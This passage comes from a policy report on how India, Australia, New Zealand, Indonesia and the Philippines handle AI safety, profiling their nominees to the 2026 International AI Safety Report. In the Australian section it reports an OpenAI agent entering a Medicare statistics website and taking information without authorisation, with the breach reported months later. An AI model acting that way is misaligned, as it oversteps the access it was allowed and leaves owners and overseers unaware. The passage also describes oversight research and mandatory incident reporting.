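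The note shows Indian influence. Its first draft borrowed principles from the Indian guidelines, and Ravindran said his co-chairs never disagreed with him about the substance. Japan's preference for voluntary guidelines probably made agreement easier. The group consisted of countries and international organisations, and companies had no seats.

AI companies made separate promises at the summit to publish data on how people use their models and to pay attention to the needs of the Global South. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, adds that the summit encouraged them to invest in safety research and join multilingual testing. Ravindran valued the usage data most, because a government cannot plan for job losses without knowing which sectors are adopting AI. He acknowledged that the commitments were light and that two companies had declined to sign. The promises he described would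 help governments track AI's economic effects, but they add little to what developers had promised in Seoul about dangerous capabilities.

### Frontier risk and the two countries

By June 2026, Ravindran was treating the risks of frontier AI as urgent. Models had begun to find software vulnerabilities and carry out multistep attacks without human help, which he said few people had expected. He was more worried that openly available models were acquiring similar abilities, because nobody can restrict access to those.

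He did not regard this as a catastrophe, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. He expected automated checks to become a routine part of writing software. The outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders move first. Indian developers had concentrated on other uses of AI, and he was unsure whether their models could do this work, so he wanted India to start at once with whatever foreign models it could get.

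This is in tension with his advice to put deployment first. A country that does so will have more hospitals and offices running on AI, and so more to protect, when a new attack capability appears. India was unprepared for a risk that was well short of existential, so a country can reject talk of extinction and still need to study frontier models early.

Singh asked about the concentration of the most capable models in a few countries, and Ravindran corrected "a few" to two, presumably the United States and China. He would like India to join them. Failing that, India could bargain with access to its large market. He expected governments to control much of the access to the strongest models, which would make access a matter for negotiation between states. He admitted he had no good answer to what a fair arrangement would look like.

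Events soon supported what he had said about the negotiations. In July, IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that India was negotiating with the US government for access to Project Glasswing, through which the American developer Anthropic lets selected organisations use a restricted model to secure their software. India wanted to use the model to test critical digital infrastructure.

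Indian regulation may be changing too. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The guidelines use that term for building legal requirements into the design of systems, such as software that checks for consent before sharing personal data. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late and the ministry had cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason. Ravindran's committee had made its advice against a separate law conditional on the current assessment of risks, and the government now seems less sure of that assessment.

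### The 2026 Report and the UN panel

The 2026 Report focuses on emerging risks and largely leaves discrimination and the use of personal data without consent to other assessments. India's own guidelines are broader and include both, so the Indian minister's foreword does not show that India shares the Report's narrower focus.

Asked to recommend a document on AI safety, Ravindran chose the International AI Safety Report but preferred the previous version, saying he disagreed with many things in the current one. He did not say what they were. A plausible guess is that he objects to its narrower scope, given his interest in wider social effects. His remark is unusual because he is listed as an author of the 2026 Report and could have asked for a printed dissent under the panel's rules.

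In February 2026 the UN General Assembly also appointed Ravindran to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts whose term runs until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres said that the members would serve in a personal capacity and provide the assessments themselves. On the Report's panel, by contrast, Ravindran holds a government's seat and comments on other people's drafts.

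The United Nations' *Panel Members* includes people from six of the eight countries, but only India has the same person on both panels.

| Country | Nominee for the 2026 Report | Member of the UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Hiroaki Kitano | Yutaka Matsuo, University of Tokyo |
| South Korea | Kyoung Mu Lee | Juho Kim, KAIST |
| Singapore | Denise Wong | Leslie Teo, AI Singapore |
| India | Balaraman Ravindran | Balaraman Ravindran |
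| Australia | Liming Zhu | Qinghua Lu, CSIRO |
| New Zealand | Gill Jolly | None |
| Indonesia | Hammam Riza | None |
| Philippines | Apparently Leandro Angelo Aguirre | Maria Ressa, journalist and co-chair |

Bengio is the UN panel's other co-chair, so Ravindran works with him on both bodies. Belonging to both lets Ravindran raise in one what the other leaves out, such as emotional dependence on AI. It also complicates his independence, because he sits on India's expert committee, which advises the government on its diplomatic positions on AI. He may help assess the evidence for the UN and then advise a member state on how to negotiate over it.

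## Australia, New Zealand, Indonesia and the Philippines

The Australian government proposed mandatory AI rules in 2024 and backed away from them in 2025. In November 2026, it promised a safety regulator after an AI agent got into a government website. Australia is the only one of these four countries in the international network of AI safety institutes. New Zealand, Indonesia and the Philippines have relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary guidance.

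### Fox and Zhu

Bronwyn Fox is a materials scientist known for her work on carbon fibre, and she appears to have said little in public about the risks of general-purpose AI. She may have contributed to the 2025 Report both as a panel nominee and as a member of a temporary government expert group. She was CSIRO's chief scientist when the government appointed her to the 12-member group, which advised the industry department on testing, transparency and accountability, according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young appointed to AI expert group*. The group later reviewed the Report's draft. Simpson-Young, another member, runs the Gradient Institute, a non-profit research body that also reviewed the draft. The list of Australian reviewers therefore probably overstates the number of independent opinions.

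Liming Zhu's work is much closer to AI safety. ASPI's *Liming Zhu*, a speaker profile from a Canberra think tank, describes him as a software engineer with more than 400 publications who has worked on AI standards for the International Organization for Standardization and on Australia's own AI safety standards and guidance. According to CSIRO's *Liming Zhu*, he directed Data61, the agency's digital research arm, in 2025 and 2026 and is on the leadership team of the Responsible AI Research Centre.

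Zhu's work treats AI risk mainly as an engineering problem. One example is the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2024), which he wrote with Qinghua Lu, now a member of the UN scientific panel, and other colleagues. They argued that ethical principles such as fairness and accountability give engineers almost no guidance on what to build, and that technical research had concentrated on the few principles that are easy to express in mathematics. They wanted to know what people could do about the rest of the system.

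They conducted a multivocal literature review, which covers academic papers as well as company documents, government guidance and other informal sources. From these they extracted "patterns", which are reusable solutions to recurring problems. For each pattern they described the problem, the solution, its benefits and drawbacks, and known uses. Some patterns concern governance, such as a risk committee or a certification scheme, and others concern the development process or the design of the product. One design pattern is a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that keeps the data investigators would need after an accident. Another is a switch that lets a user turn off the AI component while the rest of the system keeps running.

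The catalogue is useful to a company that has accepted a principle but does not know what to do next. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the review collected patterns that people recommend and use without measuring whether any of them prevents harm. Some of the patterns, such as a switch, also assume that a person will notice trouble in time, so they are of little help if an AI agent does its damage before anyone looks.

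### The argument over mandatory rules

In September 2024 the Australian government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails" for companies, such as testing systems before use, keeping records and letting people challenge decisions. A proposals paper released with it suggested making similar guardrails compulsory for high-risk AI. AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* reports that the paper also offered a definition of high-risk AI and three ways to put the rules into law. The lightest option was to amend existing laws sector by sector, and the heaviest was to pass a single AI act for the whole economy.

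The two lists of guardrails differed mainly in their last item. The voluntary standard called for companies to consult the people their systems affect, while the proposed rules would have required companies to demonstrate compliance. The paper also suggested covering the most capable general-purpose models whatever their use, because nobody can foresee every use.

By 2025 the government had come to favour a light-touch approach that put productivity first, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. In October the National AI Centre, a government body that advises businesses, issued guidance that effectively replaced the voluntary standard and cut the ten guardrails to six practices, as MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* explains. Under the National AI Plan, which followed in December, existing regulators stay responsible for AI harms in their own fields, according to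 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, defended this choice in a July 2026 speech. He argued that it meant "not fewer rules" but faster ones, because regulators who already understood their sectors would apply them (Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*). This is a good argument for medical devices or workplace surveillance, where a regulator knows the product and can also consider AI, but a poor one for a frontier model, which belongs to no sector until somebody uses it.

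### The Australian institute

The National AI Plan also created Australia's AI safety institute, with a budget of just under A$30 million. Before it had an institute, Australia drew on outside researchers to take part in the network's joint testing exercises.

An internal document that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released shows that some of the institute's monitoring and international work was in place while officials were still buying computer systems and recruiting staff. The officials expected in-house testing of frontier models to begin by 30 April 2026.

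By July, Charlton was describing the institute as "up and running". Kate Conroy heads it, and its staff include people who previously worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. In May, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods and expertise. Charlton also said the institute had begun testing frontier models in its first month, "with technical partners", but he named no model and gave no results. Testing with partners also requires less than the in-house capability the department had planned, so it is unclear from the speech whether the institute met its April target.

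The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute lists CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, among the institute's partners. It also mentions agreements with frontier AI developers. The institute advises regulators but has no regulatory powers.

Two research projects were under way in July. In one, the institute and the Gradient Institute are studying what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared this to city traffic, where a jam can form even if every driver follows the rules. A false or malicious instruction might likewise pass from agent to agent without any single company seeing the whole chain. CSIRO, which employs Australia's nominee, Zhu, leads the other project, on how people can oversee capable AI systems and check what they do. The institute and British partners support that work.

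In the same speech, Charlton cited the 2026 Report's finding that there was now evidence of risks once thought theoretical. This is one of the clearer cases of a government using the Report domestically. Zhu was in the audience, but it is unclear from the speech whether he contributed to it.

Kimberlee Weatherall responded within days in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), welcoming the change of tone but calling for more ambition and questioning whether the institute would be enough.

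### The Medicare breach and the planned regulator

Charlton had urged Australia to act while misbehaviour by AI systems was "still confined to the testing lab". But on 18 June 2026, about three weeks before he spoke, an OpenAI agent had already entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and taken information without authorisation. The government did not know about the breach when he spoke. OpenAI reported it in September, in an email to a generic public inbox, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026).

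The direct harm seems to have been small. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the website was open to the public and that the information has since been released. The delay was more serious. Tony Burke, the cyber security minister, later said that AI had cut the time to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, three months is a very long time for a government not to know that an agent has been inside its systems. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

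The government had already begun moving back towards legislation before it learned of the breach. On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, which White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes as a significant shift from voluntary instruments. But most of the details were about data centres and artists' work. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised to make large data centres pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently, and to give artists control over the use of their work in training AI. They also set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and expected parliament to legislate in early 2027.

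The breach brought frontier safety into that legislation. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident and announced a safety regulator with the power to impose large fines. Developers of frontier models would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- report security incidents to the government quickly
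- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish their safety frameworks
- adapt as the rules change.

The duty to report would also cover "misaligned" behaviour, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions. An agent can break into a website without any human attacker, and a law that requires reports only of hacks on a company's own systems might miss such a case. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying that no such incident had been reported to any government before. According to Marles, Australia's institute would carry out the independent testing.

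The regulator does not exist yet, and the government has not set the penalties. The regulator's leverage would come from the Australian market, since the standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate there. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supports the standards but argues that the regulator can be effective only if Australia becomes part of the frontier supply chain, which would mean attracting the computing power used to train models. She sees copyright licensing as the first obstacle. The government has ruled out the exception for text and data mining that developers want, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

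Arabia is right that a regulator can inspect training more easily when it happens in the regulator's own country. Her argument is less persuasive for the June breach, where the main gap was that Australia didn't require OpenAI to report promptly. That requirement would have been just as useful wherever OpenAI trained the model.

The 2026 Report can help with only part of this programme. Bengio and colleagues cover cyberattacks, loss of control and company safety frameworks, but they dropped the 2025 Report's coverage of environmental effects and copyright. Much of what Albanese announced in July concerns those two subjects.

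Australian organisations were unusually well represented among the Report's reviewers. The Gradient Institute, Old Ways New (an Indigenous-owned consultancy) and the AI security company Harmony Intelligence reviewed both the 2025 and 2026 Reports. Good Ancestors Policy, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, and The Ethics Centre joined them in reviewing the 2026 Report.

### New Zealand

Gill Jolly is a volcanologist who worked on natural hazards at GNS Science, a government research institute, before becoming a science adviser at the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment. She appears to have said little in public about AI. But volcanologists get practice in advising officials about rare and severe events on incomplete evidence, which is a large part of the Report's purpose.

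New Zealand published its first national AI strategy in July 2025. It mainly aims to get businesses to adopt AI, on the assumption that the country will mostly use models that others have built. The government decided against a separate AI law and relies on existing privacy, consumer protection and human rights laws. It issued voluntary guidance for businesses alongside the strategy.

Regulators can make new rules under existing law if they have the power to do so. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner used such a power to issue a binding code on biometric systems, including facial recognition, which took effect in November 2025. Where no regulator has that power, relying on existing law can leave gaps. Australia, which also relied on general laws, has since provided an example. Months after the Medicare breach, it was still unclear whether OpenAI's agent had broken any of those laws.

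New Zealand appears to have no AI safety institute. A country that only uses foreign models could reasonably leave testing to larger partners, but it would then depend on them to share their findings and to test for problems that matter locally.

The AI Forum New Zealand, whose members include technology companies, reviewed the drafts of the 2025 and 2026 Reports, and both Reports list it under civil society. The Forum promotes the use of AI as well as its responsible development, so its comments are not a substitute for those of a public testing body.

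### Indonesia

Hammam Riza is a computer scientist who specialised in language technology, including machine translation for Indonesian. He led BPPT, the government's technology agency, when it produced Indonesia's national AI strategy in 2020. KORIKA, which he represents on the panel, was set up afterwards to bring together government, universities and companies to carry out the strategy. Like Ravindran in India, he helped shape the policy of the government that nominated him.

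Riza's public statements have mostly been about whether Indonesia has the data, computing power and trained people to build AI for its own languages and needs. On this view, dependence on foreign systems is itself a risk, though a different one from those the 2026 Report focuses on.

The strategy runs to 2045, the centenary of Indonesian independence. Its priorities are health, public administration, education and research, food security, and transport and cities, and ethics is one of its areas of work. It predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so it is a poor guide to how Indonesia would handle a frontier model with dangerous capabilities.

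The government has since tried to fill in the rules. In a December 2023 circular on AI ethics, the communications ministry asked companies to follow principles such as transparency and security, but it created no new penalties. In August 2025 the ministry published a draft national roadmap and draft ethics guidelines for comment, which the government planned to turn into two presidential regulations. A presidential regulation does not need parliament's approval, so it is quicker to issue than a law, but it is a weaker basis for penalties. It is unconfirmed whether the president had signed either regulation by late 2026.

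In January 2026 Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to create sexualised images of real people. The government could do this under its existing powers over online content. Blocking is a strong threat against a consumer product, but it works only after the harm has become visible, and it does nothing about a model that people can download and run themselves.

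No Indonesian organisation is among the named civil society and industry reviewers of the 2025 or 2026 Report. Riza's seat was therefore Indonesia's only formal way to comment on the drafts, so the lack of information about what he said is a greater loss for Indonesia than the same gap is for Australia.

### The Philippines and ASEAN

Dominic Ligot is a data analyst who founded CirroLytix, a company that applies data analysis to social problems. He has spoken about AI more than most of the other nominees have, especially about disinformation, data ethics and jobs. Jobs are a pressing concern in the Philippines, where call centres and other outsourced office work employ well over a million people and generative AI can already do some of their tasks.

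Leandro Angelo Aguirre, who apparently replaced him, has a narrower brief. His office, the National Privacy Commission, enforces the Data Privacy Act of 2012. In December 2024 it issued guidance on how the Act applies to personal data used in training and testing AI systems, as well as in finished products. Companies must be open about that use, have a lawful basis for it and be accountable for the results.

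The Philippine nominee for the 2025 Report, which had a section on privacy, was an analyst with broad interests. The country seems to have nominated a privacy regulator for the 2026 Report, which dropped that section. Aguirre appears to have said little in public about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

Philippine AI policy otherwise consists mostly of plans for growth. In July 2024, the trade department launched a second version of its national AI roadmap and a centre for AI research. Members of Congress have introduced many bills to regulate AI, but the election commission moved faster, requiring candidates in the 2025 elections to disclose their use of AI in campaign material. The rule was narrow and addressed a harm already familiar to Filipinos.

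The Philippines' most ambitious idea was a regional legal framework for AI. In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the House of Representatives, said the country would propose one to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) when it chaired the group in 2026. He wanted to base the framework on a Philippine law that Congress had yet to pass.

The proposal went against ASEAN's usual practice. ASEAN's guide to AI governance and ethics, which ministers endorsed in February 2024, is voluntary, and so is its 2025 supplement on generative AI. ASEAN decides by consensus, so any member can block a binding text, and Singapore in particular has built its policy on voluntary frameworks. Companies also prefer the existing guide because it lets each country adapt the advice to its own laws. The case for common rules is that a market of more than 600 million people has considerable power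 over foreign developers, which a single Southeast Asian country lacks.

Romualdez resigned as speaker in September 2025, before the Philippines began its year as ASEAN chair, and it is unconfirmed whether ASEAN took up his proposal in 2026. Members may find it easier to agree on cooperation in testing. In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders endorsed a regional AI safety network, which Malaysia had promoted. The network could give Indonesia and the Philippines access to expertise that neither has in a national institute, if members pay for staff and computing power.
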